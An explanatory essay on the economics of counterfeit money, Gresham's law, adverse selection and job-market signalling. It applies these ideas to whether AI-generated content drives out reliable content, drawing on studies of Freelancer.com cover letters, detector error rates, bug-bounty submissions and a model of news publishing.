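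The Bank of England used this power to replace its paper notes with polymer ones between 2016 and 2022, which left forgers with fewer easy designs to copy. The Bank's *Number of paper banknotes* (2026) shows that people had returned nearly 3 billion paper notes since the change began and 356 million were still outstanding. The outstanding notes keep their face value, so their owners are much better off than people who missed the 1696 deadlines for clipped silver. The Bank also credits police work and the growth of electronic payments for the fall in forgery since 2019.

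Scottish notes have a much higher rate of forgery than Bank of England notes. UK Finance's *Counterfeit notes* gives about 376 fakes per million Scottish notes for 2024, when the rate for Bank of England notes was roughly 20. Three commercial banks issue Scottish notes in different designs, which may make fakes harder to spot, but UK Finance does not explain the higher rate.

### American banknotes before the Civil War

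The United States once had a far more extreme version of this problem. It had only three banks in 1787, according to Dillistin's *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors*. By the mid-1800s, hundreds of banks were issuing notes in their own designs. Each note was the bank's promise to pay the holder in coin. A shopkeeper who received a note from a distant bank might never have seen a genuine example, and the bank that could verify it might be several days' journey away.

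Publishers sold guides to help people identify counterfeit notes. The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters* counts more than eighty published before 1870. Thompson's, one of the best known, listed counterfeits and had to be updated as new ones appeared. Some fakes exploited confusion between banks with similar names. The Library of Congress (2017) describes a note found by the Farmers Bank in Troy, New York, that actually came from the Farmers Bank in Texas.

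Merchants also paid for lessons in detecting counterfeit notes. Testimonials in Foote's *The Universal Counterfeit and Altered Bank Note Detector, at Sight* include one from a New York clothier who called his lesson "about the best three dollars I have spent". Another customer said the system was infallible if one applied all the rules, but a busy shop assistant was unlikely to do so. The testimonials show that merchants would pay to avoid fakes, but because they are advertisements, they are poor evidence that the lessons worked.

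The guides helped some merchants refuse forged notes, but The Historic New Orleans Collection says they more often helped forgers, who could study the illustrations too. In the early 1860s the *New York Times*, quoted in Commonplace's *Accept No Imitations*, still wrote that "every merchant has his pile of counterfeit money". Many merchants therefore had a strong reason to check notes, but checking was expensive and unreliable.

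The federal government began issuing standard paper money during the Civil War and soon taxed the state banks' notes out of use, so people had only a few designs to learn. The government also created the Secret Service to pursue forgers. Thompson's banknote guide widened its coverage in 1866 and became *American Banker*, which is still published.

### The economics of checking

*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) uses a model to explain why forgery persists even when one issuer makes good notes and machines check them. In the model, both forgers and honest people respond to incentives. Forgers decide whether to make fakes and how good to make them, and honest people decide how carefully to examine each note before accepting it.

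An honest person loses money only if three things happen. Somebody hands over a fake, the person fails to notice, and the next recipient catches it. People choose the amount of effort that minimises

effort + κ × (1 − v) × δ × Δ

where κ is the share of notes that are fake, v is the chance of spotting a fake, δ is the chance that the next recipient will spot it, and Δ is the note's face value. More effort raises v, and a better fake lowers it. People therefore check more carefully when fakes are common, when the note is valuable or when the next recipient is strict.

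Forgers enter the business until it stops being profitable. Suppose it costs $1,000 to make and distribute 100 fake $20 notes, including an allowance for the risk of prison. The forger breaks even if half of them pass. If people catch fewer than half, more forgers enter, fakes become more common, and people start checking more carefully. If they catch more than half, forgers leave and people check less carefully. With $50 notes at the same cost, the forger would break even if only a fifth passed, so people would have to catch four-fifths of them. In practice, forgers spend more to make better copies of valuable notes. In the American data, the share of fakes that got into circulation fell by less than half between the $5 note and the $100 note.

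The forgers' costs thus determine how much checking is needed to stop more of them from entering. The share of fakes settles at the level that makes people willing to do that much checking:

κ = m ÷ (δ × Δ)

where m is the cost of a small increase in the chance of spotting a fake, per unit of that increase. The share cannot settle at zero if the note is valuable enough to forge. With no fakes about, nobody would check, and forging would pay again. This result depends on letting people choose how hard to look. Shao and Fung (2016), in *Counterfeit quality and verification in a monetary exchange*, note that several earlier models predicted no forgery at all, although real forgery had recently risen quickly in some countries.

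Quercioli and Smith estimate that about one in 10,000 US notes is fake. At that rate, even a perfect check of a $20 note is worth at most a fifth of a cent, so it makes sense for a cashier to do no more than glance at it.

Some of the best evidence for the model comes from notes that commercial banks send on to the Federal Reserve. A larger proportion of fake $1 and $5 notes than of fake $20s and $50s get past shops and banks and reach the Federal Reserve undetected. This happens even though low-value notes have the worst forgeries, probably because hardly anybody examines them.

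The model also predicts that when forging becomes cheaper, fakes become more common and better made, and people put more effort into checking but may catch a smaller share. Scanners and colour printers provided a test. Digital methods accounted for 14% of the fake $20 notes passed in the United States in 1995 and 88% in 1998, excluding fakes from Colombia. Between 1970 and 1985, police seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it reached the public, but between 2000 and 2007 they seized only about 20%. Quercioli and Smith attribute the change mainly to cheaper forging. Part of it may simply be that someone who prints a few notes at home has no large stock for police to find.

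In the model, heavier penalties reduce forgery but also lead people to check less. Making notes easier to check reduces forgery too, and it improves detection while people spend less effort on checking. Canada's first multicoloured notes, in the 1970s, were easy to check and hard to forge, because anyone could notice the colours and few forgers could print them. The rate of fakes passed to the public fell by 93% to 99% from its peak, depending on the note. The benefit did not last, and Canada had about 470 fakes per million notes in 2004.

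### Who has a reason to check

A security feature works only if the people who receive the money have a reason to check it. A shopkeeper looks at a £20 note because the bank may reject it and nobody will refund the loss. If the bank accepted every note, a fake would be worth as much to the shopkeeper as a real one, and the shopkeeper could ignore the hologram. English farmers likewise had no reason to refuse clipped shillings while the Exchequer accepted them at face value.

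Making the holder bear the loss gives people a reason to pass fakes on. Someone who finds a fake £20 note in the till can hand it to the police and lose £20, or commit a crime by giving it to the next customer. The model assumes that nobody knowingly passes on a fake. Automatic sorting makes the system depend less on people's honesty, because the machines check every note they handle and reject the fakes they detect regardless of who bears the loss.

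Most photographs and articles never reach anyone who checks them as a bank checks notes. The crab seller had a reason to examine the customer's pictures because the seller paid the refund. People who forward a false photograph to friends usually lose nothing when one of them recognises it as false, so they have little reason to look for a security mark, however good it is.

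## When bad money drives out good

Gresham's law, usually quoted as "bad money drives out good", is often false in that form. Sir Thomas Gresham, a merchant who managed the English Crown's borrowing in Antwerp, told the new queen, Elizabeth I, in 1558 that debasement of the coinage had driven England's gold abroad. The economist Henry Macleod named the law after him three centuries later, although the idea was ancient. *The Tale of Gresham's Law* (Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau, 2005) traces it to a comedy by Aristophanes, written when Athens was short of silver and copper coins had replaced silver ones in everyday use.

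Mundell (1998), in *Uses and Abuses of Gresham's Law in the History of Money*, thinks the popular version reverses what happened, because the currencies that came to dominate international trade, from the Roman denarius to the dollar, were strong ones. He says cheap money drives out dear money "if they exchange for the same price", but only when the dear money is worth more in some other use, such as melting or paying foreigners, and there is enough cheap money to replace it. Roman hoards contain coins struck three centuries apart, some badly worn. When there are too few worn coins to make every payment, people have to spend the new ones too. If there is more money than people need, the best coins leave circulation first.

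The main disagreement is over why anyone would accept a bad coin at the price of a good one.

### Two shillings and a coat

Suppose two kinds of shilling are in use, each with a face value of 12 pence. The good one contains 12 pence worth of silver and the bad one contains 7, and everybody can tell them apart. A tailor will sell a coat for 84 pence worth of silver, which is seven good shillings or twelve bad ones.

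Suppose first that the law makes everyone accept both coins at 12 pence and punishes anyone who refuses. If the tailor asks seven shillings, the customer can pay in bad coins and give up only 49 pence worth of silver. The tailor expects this and asks twelve shillings instead. The customer then pays in bad coins, because twelve good ones would contain 144 pence worth of silver. The customer does better to use bad coins whatever the price, and the tailor does better to ask twelve shillings whichever coins the customer uses, provided the sale goes through. The tailor ends up with 84 pence worth of silver, as in an honest bargain, but both people have had to handle twelve coins instead of seven. Both would have been slightly better off with the lower price and good coins, but neither could trust the other to cooperate.

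Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas. *Salvaging Gresham's Law* (Selgin, 1996) uses one to explain how laws against discriminating between coins can systematically drive good money out of use.

People then hoard the good shillings, send them abroad or melt them down. Seven of them contain enough silver for twelve bad ones, so their owner would gain five shillings if the mint coined the metal free of charge. The English Mint offered an even better deal in April 1551, near the end of the debasement that Gresham complained about. Figures in *After the debasement (1544-51)*, by the economic historian Ling-Fan Li (2025), show that it paid £6 in new base coin for a pound weight of sterling silver. Coins from before the debasement with a face value of only £2.43 contained that much silver.

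Now suppose the law lets the tailor value coins freely. The tailor asks seven shillings in good coin or twelve in bad, so a bad shilling passes for 7 pence. The customer gives up 84 pence worth of silver either way and has no reason to hoard the good coins, so both kinds can stay in use.

In the first case, the tailor raises prices at once, which real sellers may not do. Mundell points out that bad coins at first replace good ones without adding to the money supply, so prices rise mainly after the good coins have gone. A seller who can pay taxes in bad coin at face value also has less reason to ask for more of it. This helps explain why English prices rose so little before 1695, although heavy silver had almost disappeared from everyday payments.

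### Does the law need a law?

Tudor governments punished people for valuing coins as they pleased. According to George Selgin, the penalties included fines, prison and forfeiting the money involved. The French revolutionary government threatened to execute people who discounted its paper money, the assignats, against coin, and silver and gold coins disappeared from use.

In *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy* (1983), Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, doubted that such orders often worked. They argued that the supposed law had no convincing explanation and many overlooked exceptions. A mint that actually exchanged good coins for bad at a fixed rate would soon be ruined, because traders would keep bringing it bad coins and taking away good ones. Rolnick and Weber also doubted that any ruler could impose such a rate on the public, and they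 expected people to use undervalued coins at a premium, above face value.

In their account, undervalued money disappears only when using it at anything other than face value is too much trouble. A merchant can easily add 1% to the value of a gold coin, but no coin is small enough to make up a 1% difference on a penny. Good small change therefore tends to vanish, while good large coins stay in use at a premium.

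One of their examples is the Spanish dollar, which circulated in the United States alongside the American silver dollar. It contained 373.5 grains of silver, 0.6% more than the American coin's 371.25. *When Does Good Money Drive Out Bad Money*, the Chinese University of Hong Kong's summary of the debate, reports that the Spanish dollar passed at a premium of 0.25% to 1% and still made up 22% of the value of American coin in 1830. England in the 1690s also fits their account, since guineas passed at a premium while full-weight shillings disappeared.

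Selgin replied that Rolnick and Weber had attacked a version of the law that nobody held. The law requires only that people risk punishment for valuing good and bad coins differently, not that anybody exchange them at the official rate. Their examples involved gold and silver used together, or paper money, whereas all the early statements of the law were about debased coins. They also cited California during and after the Civil War, where people accepted federal paper money at a discount to gold. Selgin points out that local authorities refused to enforce the federal law, so the condition for Gresham's law was missing. He also argues that convenience alone cannot explain why bad money has won so much more often, because it could favour either kind of money, depending on which one sellers used to mark their prices.

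Economists Robert Greenfield and Hugh Rockoff re-examined Rolnick and Weber's American examples and concluded that bad money had driven out good in those too, according to an earlier version of Li's paper, *After the Great Debasement, 1544-51* (2009).

Selgin's argument about convenience is persuasive, but punishment cannot explain every case. Americans quickly stopped spending their silver quarters after the government introduced quarters made of cheaper metal in 1965. Even without the threat of prison, they were unlikely to haggle with a cashier over a few cents. Rulers also could not always enforce the values they set for coins. In 1577 the French court that supervised the mints admitted that the king had been forced to raise the official value of coins to match what people were already paying for them.

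The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The risk of punishment is one of the costs of using a coin at anything but face value, and Rolnick and Weber allowed for strict legal tender laws among those costs. The two sides still disagree about how often inconvenience alone is enough to keep coins trading at face value.

### The cost of checking

Good coins can also disappear because people cannot tell them from bad ones. In the 1390s the Duchess of Brabant, a rival of the Count of Flanders, set up a mint near his to make copies of his coins with slightly less silver. One of the count's officials complained that "simple people" accepted the copies as equal to the originals.

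Checking coins took expertise or expensive equipment. Goldsmiths tested the purity of metal by rubbing it on a touchstone, but Li reports that this took expertise and was accurate only to within two or three percentage points. In Elizabeth's reign, a balance with a set of coin weights cost between 37 and 54 pence, or five to eight days' pay for a master mason.

To see how this affects the coat example, suppose that people may value coins freely but cannot tell the two shillings apart by eye. Half of all shillings are bad, and a goldsmith charges 10 pence to test a payment of any size. Someone who accepts a bad shilling for 12 pence and later has to part with it for its silver loses 5 pence. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if

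number of coins × share that are bad × 5 pence > 10 pence

If half the coins are bad, the expected loss equals the cost of testing at four coins, so nobody tests a payment of less than four shillings. If only one coin in ten is bad, nobody tests a payment of less than twenty shillings. A single shilling is never worth testing at this price, because the recipient can lose at most 5 pence on it. As with banknotes, even a large payment is not worth testing if the next person will accept the bad coins at face value.

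Anyone who can tell good coins from bad will spend the bad ones in small payments and save the good ones for large payments, where they will be tested and accepted at full value. Poor people, who make mostly small payments, end up with most of the bad coin. Velde, Weber and Wright (1999), in *A Model of Commodity Money, with Applications to Gresham's Law*, find that when information is imperfect, light and heavy coins may circulate together by weight or by tale (by count), or only one kind may circulate, or neither.

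A few experts in the market can make matters worse. Dutu's *Moneychangers, Private Information and Gresham's Law in Late Medieval Europe* describes how moneychangers weighed coins, kept the heavy ones and paid out the light ones. They had no reason to offer a premium for heavy coins, because their customers did not know which coins were heavy. The moneychangers' skill protected the public only if they shared what they knew. Hostiensis, a thirteenth-century church lawyer, accused moneychangers of melting the best coins, and Copernicus made the same complaint about goldsmiths in Prussia in 1526.

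### Where good money won

Florence began striking its gold florin in 1252 and never tried to impose an unrealistic value on it. Merchants could price it as they liked, and it remained in use. Venice's ducat succeeded abroad in a similar way. No government could force foreigners outside its territory to accept a coin at face value, so reducing the coin's gold would have made it less attractive to them.

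Merchants could also protect themselves from bad coin at home. Li tested this using the exchange rate between London and Antwerp during the English debasement. Before the debasement, a pound bought about 27 Flemish shillings. By 1551 the newest English silver coins contained 83% less silver, so the pound should have fallen to about 4½ Flemish shillings if merchants were settling their debts in those coins. The lowest rate that year was 12s. 9d., and Li infers that merchants were using gold and older, better silver. The evidence is indirect, since there is no record of which coins they used, and the rate did fall sharply in 1551 as gold left the country. But it suggests that good money stayed in use longer among people who knew what they were being offered.

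Private companies struck gold coins in California after the gold rush. Selgin, drawing on a 1976 article by Brian Summers, says that the coins were denominated in dollars but not legal tender, so people could refuse them or value them as they wished. The better coins took over the market and less reputable mints failed, because people did not trust the inferior coins to be worth a dollar and found it too much trouble to value each by its gold content. In this case, the inconvenience of using coins at anything but face value helped the better coins.

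The freedom to refuse bad money helps only people who can identify it, and American shopkeepers often could not tell which private banknotes of the same period were bad.

### Elizabeth I and the base shillings

When Elizabeth became queen, good and debased silver coins were circulating together. Edward VI's government had returned to a high standard in 1551 and halved the face value of the debased coins, so a debased shilling, or testoon, passed for sixpence. Most testoons had about nine-tenths as much silver as good coins worth sixpence, but the worst had less than half.

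Elizabeth's government reduced the value of the testoons again in September 1560. Treasure Realm's *Queen Elizabeth, A. D. 1558*, a transcription of an old history of English money, gives the new rates. The better testoons fell to 4½ pence, a second, baser sort fell to 2¼ pence, and a third sort became worthless. Many people could not tell the first two apart, so officials travelled to the counties and stamped the better ones with a portcullis and the baser ones with a greyhound.

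A declaration issued the next day explained why. Sellers already refused to accept a testoon as sixpence and asked for one and a half or two for goods worth sixpence. Although the Mint had struck large amounts of good money, none of it was "commonly current", because people had exported or hoarded it.

The new rates removed the reason to hoard good coins. Based on the silver contents Li gives, both stamped testoons now contained about a fifth more silver per penny of face value than the new good coins, so the base coins were now the ones worth melting. Selgin cites this devaluation as an example of how changing the legal value of bad coin can bring good coin back into use. A special mint in the Tower of London then melted 631,950 pounds of base coin in a year. A proclamation of June 1561, catalogued by the Grub Street Project as *By the Quene*, ended the use of base coins on 20 July but let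 people exchange them at the Mint until 20 September.

The owners of base coins paid for this. They immediately lost a quarter of the value of a better testoon and more than 60% of the value of a baser one. According to the declaration, the queen would make little gain or loss, but the Mint's accounts suggest that she gained. The Mint took in base money valued at about £638,000, recovered enough fine silver to make about £733,000 in new coin, and spent about £13,000 on coining. In 1696, by contrast, taxpayers bore most of the loss.

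The declaration may have exaggerated how much good coin had disappeared. Li compares the Mint's output of fine coin from 1551 to 1558 with a senior Mint official's estimate from January 1559, and concludes that about 86% of the fine silver was still circulating. At most 36.5% of Edward's fine silver had gone, and only about 4% of Mary's. In 2009 Li concluded from these results that Gresham's law had been rather ineffective, but the 2025 version calls its operation "partial and conditional". The official's estimate may have included hoarded coins, which were still in England but were not being spent. A slow loss is also plausible, because after 1551 most base coins had nearly as much silver for their face value as the good ones.

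Gresham's law in Selgin's sense applies to content only if something forces people to treat good and bad items alike, even when they can tell the difference, and the owners of good items have somewhere better to use them. Suppose a website pays the same fee for every article and forbids its editors to pay more for original reporting. Even if the editors know exactly which articles a machine wrote, a reporter with a good story will sell it elsewhere. Labelling the machine-written articles wouldn't help, because the editors can already identify them. The site would have to let editors pay different prices, or reduce the fee for the worse articles as Elizabeth reduced the value of testoons. Most readers don't have to treat good and bad content alike, since they can ignore anything they don't trust.

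### Adverse selection

Good shillings can disappear from circulation even if no law fixes their value. Suppose again that half of all shillings are bad, and that only a shilling's owner knows which kind it is. Someone who is offered a shilling will value it at 9½ pence, halfway between 12 and 7. The owner of a good one can get 12 pence for the silver and won't spend it for less. Soon only bad shillings are offered, so people value every shilling at 7 pence.

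Economists call this adverse selection. The best-known account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses the example of second-hand cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad car. Sellers know whether their cars are lemons but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, and the owners of good ones keep them.

Akerlof shows that such a market can collapse completely. In his model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car would be worth selling if buyers could see its quality. At a price p, however, only owners of cars with a quality below p will sell. The average quality of those cars is p/2, which makes them worth three-quarters of p to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for them, and since this is true at every price, no cars are sold.

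Under less extreme assumptions, good cars can stay on the market. In an example from MIT lecture notes, they leave only when more than 40% of all cars are lemons.

Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law but said the analogy was incomplete. Buyers pay the same for good and bad cars because they cannot tell them apart, whereas he presumed that both buyers and sellers could tell good money from bad. The Duchess of Brabant's coins show that some episodes people describe as Gresham's law were closer to his market for lemons.

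Adverse selection applies to content if producers know its quality but readers cannot judge it before they buy or read it. The producers' reward must also depend on the average quality that readers expect, and be too small to make careful work worthwhile. A traveller choosing between guidebooks by unknown authors is in roughly this position, whereas someone who has read the same newspaper for ten years has learned how reliable it is.

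The remedy is to give readers good evidence of quality in advance. Guarantees, brand names and certificates do this for other goods, and a publisher could offer refunds for errors or pay an independent body to inspect its work. A merchant who can recognise good cars can also profit by vouching for them, although Akerlof warns that such institutions can gain too much power. Telling readers that a machine wrote something helps only to the extent that its origin indicates its quality.

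### When a signal becomes cheap for everyone

Akerlof's buyers have no way to judge the quality of what they are offered. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers cannot see how productive applicants are either, but they can see their education. Kurlat and Scheuer, who extend this model, state that it works if education is harder to obtain for less productive workers. Education can then help employers tell workers apart even if it teaches the workers nothing useful.

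Cover letters can work the same way. Suppose a well-tailored letter is worth $30 to an applicant because it improves their chances of getting a job. Writing one takes $10 worth of time for a qualified applicant and $40 worth for an unqualified one. Only qualified applicants write them, so employers are right to take notice. If a program then reduces the cost to $1 for the qualified and $2 for the unqualified, everybody sends a good letter, and employers can no longer use the letters to identify qualified applicants.

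A letter can take little effort to write and still be informative. If the program had helped only qualified applicants, the letter would have remained just as informative and they would have wasted less time on it. A signal of this kind works as long as sending it is worth the effort for qualified people but not for unqualified ones, and it fails once it is worth the effort for unqualified people too.

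Losing a signal doesn't necessarily drive good applicants away. They may keep sending letters or stop, but either way employers have to look for other evidence. On Freelancer.com, employers gave more weight to reputation scores. The loss is also not always as large as it looks. In Spence's model as Kurlat and Scheuer describe it, education is "purely wasteful" apart from the information it gives employers, so abandoning it would at least save the effort.

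This mechanism applies to content that people trust because it would have been hard for the wrong person to produce. A photograph of damaged goods is an example if honest customers can take one easily and dishonest ones would have to fake it. The mechanism does not apply to content that people value for what it contains, such as a recipe they can try for themselves.

The remedy is to ask for something that is still harder for unqualified or dishonest people to provide. An employer could give applicants a short, supervised, paid task, and a shop could ask customers to return damaged goods before it refunds them. Employers could also make unaided letters informative again by requiring applicants to disclose that they used a writing program, but only if employers could reliably catch those who lied.

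## Whether synthetic content drives out reliable content

The fear that synthetic content will drive out reliable content combines four claims. The first is that synthetic content makes up a large and growing share of what people receive. The second is that people can't easily tell it from other content. The third is that those who rank or pay for content treat both kinds alike. The fourth is that, as a result, reliable producers give up or people stop believing them. The first three claims hold fairly well in some channels, such as job applications. The fourth has less support, and some evidence goes against it.

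### How much content is synthetic

Researchers who want to know how much of the web or the scientific literature a machine wrote usually have to run a detection program over a sample, and its mistakes distort the result. Suppose a program catches 90% of synthetic pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 2% of pages are synthetic, the program correctly flags 1.8% of all pages and wrongly flags 4.9%. The total, 6.7%, is more than three times the true share. If 40% are synthetic, it flags 39%, which is almost right. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for them:

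true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The correction works only if the error rates hold for the pages in the sample. A program tested on last year's chatbots may miss much of what this year's chatbots write, so the measured share of synthetic pages can level off while the true share keeps rising.

Freelancer.com avoids this problem because it records every click on its own AI writing tool. Galdin and Silbert found that workers used the tool for 14% of applications for coding jobs between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and July 2024, even though the tool did not exist for the first five months. Among applications after late March 2024 whose writing time they could measure, the share was about 21%. These figures are minimums for AI use, since Freelancer.com has no record of who used ChatGPT instead. Cui and colleagues found that 65% of workers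 with access to the tool tried it at least once in the first five months after its launch.

Counts of synthetic items are less informative. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) cites a Columbia Journalism Review campaign's figure of 34 million AI images produced a day. That figure does not show what share of the pictures people see are synthetic, and a web page that nobody reads does not draw readers away from other pages. On Freelancer.com, however, the machine-written proposals did reach employers, making up 12.5% of the proposals that employers appear to have considered, judging by clicks and rankings. That is only slightly less than their share of all proposals.

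### Whether people and software can tell

Campante and colleagues also tested whether newspaper readers could recognise AI images. In February and March 2025, about 8,500 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, looked at three pairs of pictures. For each pair, they had to say whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. They got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. About 2% of readers answered all three correctly, and 36% got none right.

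The researchers designed the quiz to show readers how hard the task was, so it probably exaggerates how often AI images fool people. Three pairs are also a very small sample. Outside the quiz, readers can also consider who published a photograph and whether other outlets have similar ones. But the result suggests that looking closely at a picture doesn't help much, even for people who read a serious newspaper.

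Detectors that don't rely on a watermark have to look for statistical traces of machine writing. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues call current detection tools "error-prone and unreliable", but the test they cite dates from 2023, and both the detectors and the chatbots have changed since then.

Even a fairly good detector can be unfair to individuals. Suppose an employer uses the program from the example above on 1,000 applications, of which 140 are machine-written. It correctly flags 126 of these and wrongly flags 43 of the 860 human ones, so about a quarter of the flagged applicants wrote their own applications. An employer with many applications to get through might accept that error rate, but a university that expels students for cheating should not.

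Many letters are also partly written by people. Most workers on Freelancer.com sent the AI tool's drafts with little or no editing, but some took time to revise them. Cui and colleagues found that when a worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. That is a large difference in a market where AI-assisted applications succeeded less than 1% of the time. A program that correctly identified all these letters as AI-assisted would not distinguish workers who revised their drafts from those who barely edited them.

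### How channels rank and pay for content

People who accepted shillings by tale counted them without checking how much silver they contained. Advertisers often pay for content in a similar way. If an advertiser pays a website per visit, an invented story earns as much as an investigated one with the same number of readers, though it costs much less to produce. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) bases its model of the news business on this.

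Freelancer.com also treats good and bad proposals equally. Its ranking program sorts applications mainly by the worker's reputation and past performance, and ignores the text of the proposal.

The site also limits how many applications each worker can send. A quota like this restricts the number of applications but doesn't select the better ones. In 2023 a free member could send 6 a month, a member paying $4.99 could send 50, and one paying $8.95 could send 100. The $8.95 plan was also the cheapest that included the AI tool, so the workers who could write proposals fastest could also send the most.

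After ChatGPT's release, the average coding job drew 63 applications, up from 29. Employers read about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so an application's chance of being read fell by about a third. Its chance of winning the job fell by more than half. The increase in applications hurt honest workers even if employers fully trusted what they wrote.

However, nobody forces employers to treat all proposals alike. A Tudor shopkeeper could go to prison for refusing a bad coin at face value, but an employer can ignore cover letters altogether. Advertisers can also refuse to pay for visits to websites they consider unreliable. Employers and advertisers treat good and bad content alike mostly because telling the two apart takes time and money.

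### Cover letters and who gets hired

Galdin and Silbert studied what happened when cover letters became easy to write, using about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An AI model marked the letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. The researchers gave double weight to the five questions about tailoring, and a letter scored zero on those if the worker had copied it almost entirely from another application. On a small sample, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other. Because marking cost money, the researchers marked every letter from before ChatGPT but only about 39% of later ones.

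They also timed how long workers took between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. Workers usually tailored a proposal better when they spent longer on it than on their others. The best-tailored proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as the average one.

The average score for how well workers tailored their proposals rose from 5.2 out of 18 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the spring and summer of 2024. Proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9. But employers gave tailoring less weight. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored used to help a worker as much as a $26 price cut, but later helped only as much as a $15 cut. The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release and continued when the site introduced its own tool, so AI writing was probably the cause.

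The proposals' scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. But a high score no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, although the time a worker spent on the application still did. Among proposals from the AI tool, the ones that took longer scored slightly lower, so employers could no longer use tailoring to identify workers who had made an effort. Edited AI letters did win more offers, which suggests that employers still noticed some signs of care that the scores did not measure.

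These comparisons do not show whether employers ended up hiring worse workers. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. In the model, each worker knows their own ability and how much time and trouble the job would take them. Workers choose a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More capable workers find this effort easier, so they write better proposals on average, and employers take this into account. Galdin and Silbert used the actual bids, proposals and hiring decisions to estimate how workers varied in ability and in the time and trouble a job would take them.

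They then ran the model again with proposals that carried no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, mainly because abler workers tended to have higher costs and so had to ask for more money. Without a convincing letter, they could not show that they were worth it, and cheaper workers got the jobs. Average pay fell by 5% and the number of jobs filled by 1.5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even counting the effort they saved on writing. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower pay more than made up for hiring less able workers.

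The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, because it assumes that letters have become useless, and employers in 2024 still gave them more than half their former weight. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, but the number of applicants also doubled, which alone could have lowered prices. Hiring and pay did not measurably change after the launch of the AI tool, but this does not rule out the simulated result. Cui and colleagues did not measure ability, so employers may have hired the same number of people at the same pay but chosen less well.

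A lot depends on how well reputation can replace the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in the ability that the letters used to reveal. Employers are right to use reputation, because it helps predict whether a worker will finish the job well. But it mostly measures something other than what the letters showed, so two workers with equally good records may differ a great deal in ability.

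*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that giving applicants generative AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on whether it improves the experts' applications or the non-experts' more. A tool that helps a good engineer with poor English describe her work clearly would make applications more informative. On Freelancer.com, however, the weaker writers gained the most from AI.

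*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI also improved weaker applicants' letters most. These applicants did not receive more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. This would help careful writers only if recruiters could tell which letters were written without AI.

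There is no sign that workers have left Freelancer.com in general. About 92,000 people applied for the coding jobs in the 23 months before ChatGPT's release, and about 134,000 in the 20 months after it. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of the later applications, up from 13%. Better workers may still have left in larger numbers, which these totals would not show. But the evidence so far suggests that good workers keep applying and find it harder to prove their ability.

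### When reading submissions costs too much

Reliable content can also disappear because its recipients stop accepting submissions. Software companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws may do this because an engineer has to examine every report, including the worthless ones.

Suppose a company pays $500 for each genuine report, and fixing the flaw is worth $2,000 to it. Examining a report takes $200 worth of an engineer's time, whether or not it is genuine. The cost of finding one real flaw is then

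$500 + $200 ÷ share of reports that are genuine

Each flaw costs the company $900 if half the reports are genuine, which makes the scheme well worth running. The scheme stops paying for itself when the genuine share falls below about 13%, so the company should close it if only one in ten is genuine, when each flaw costs $2,500.

Chatbots can push the share below that level by changing which reports are worth sending. If a report takes $200 worth of work to write, nobody will send one without at least a 40% chance of the $500 reward. If a chatbot can write it for $1, a chance of one in 500 is enough. The company can still tell good reports from bad ones and rewards only the good ones, but it has to pay an engineer to check them. When it closes the scheme, skilled researchers lose their income even though their reports are as good as ever.

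AI may also help people find real flaws, which could raise the share of genuine reports. The danger comes from programs that are better at writing plausible reports than at finding flaws, and from senders who don't check the reports because they lose nothing if one is wrong.

### A model of the news business

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model whether reliable news can survive when false news is cheap. In their model, many small publishers each decide how much true and false news to produce, and they earn money from the time readers spend on their sites. The model resembles Akerlof's and Spence's theories of hidden quality in some ways.

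The results depend mainly on three numbers. A share ω of readers always recognise false news and ignore it, while the rest never recognise it and divide their time according to how much each publisher produces. False news costs a fraction θ of what true news costs. A share λ of reading time goes to intermediaries, such as search engines and chatbots, that use publishers' work without sending readers to the publishers' sites.

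If both groups of readers value news equally, the condition for publishers to produce only true news simplifies to

ω + θ > 1

With 60% discerning readers, for example, false news does not pay as long as it costs more than 40% as much as true news. Below that point, the share of new material that is false is

P = 1 − [ωθ ÷ ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how much more time people spend reading when there is more to read. Suppose σ is 0.5, the value that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their graphs, and 60% of readers are discerning. If false news costs half as much as true news, nobody produces it. If its cost falls to 30%, false news makes up 59% of new material. At 20%, it makes up 86%.

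The amount of true news also falls. With the other values from the paper's graphs, publishers at first produce 28% less of it when false news costs 30% as much as true news, and 50% less when it costs 20% as much. True stories earn less than before because false stories take up some of the undiscerning readers' time. Some true news survives in the short run because discerning readers have fewer true stories to choose from and spend more time on each. As false news spreads, the extra earnings from these readers grow enough to cover the higher cost of a true story.

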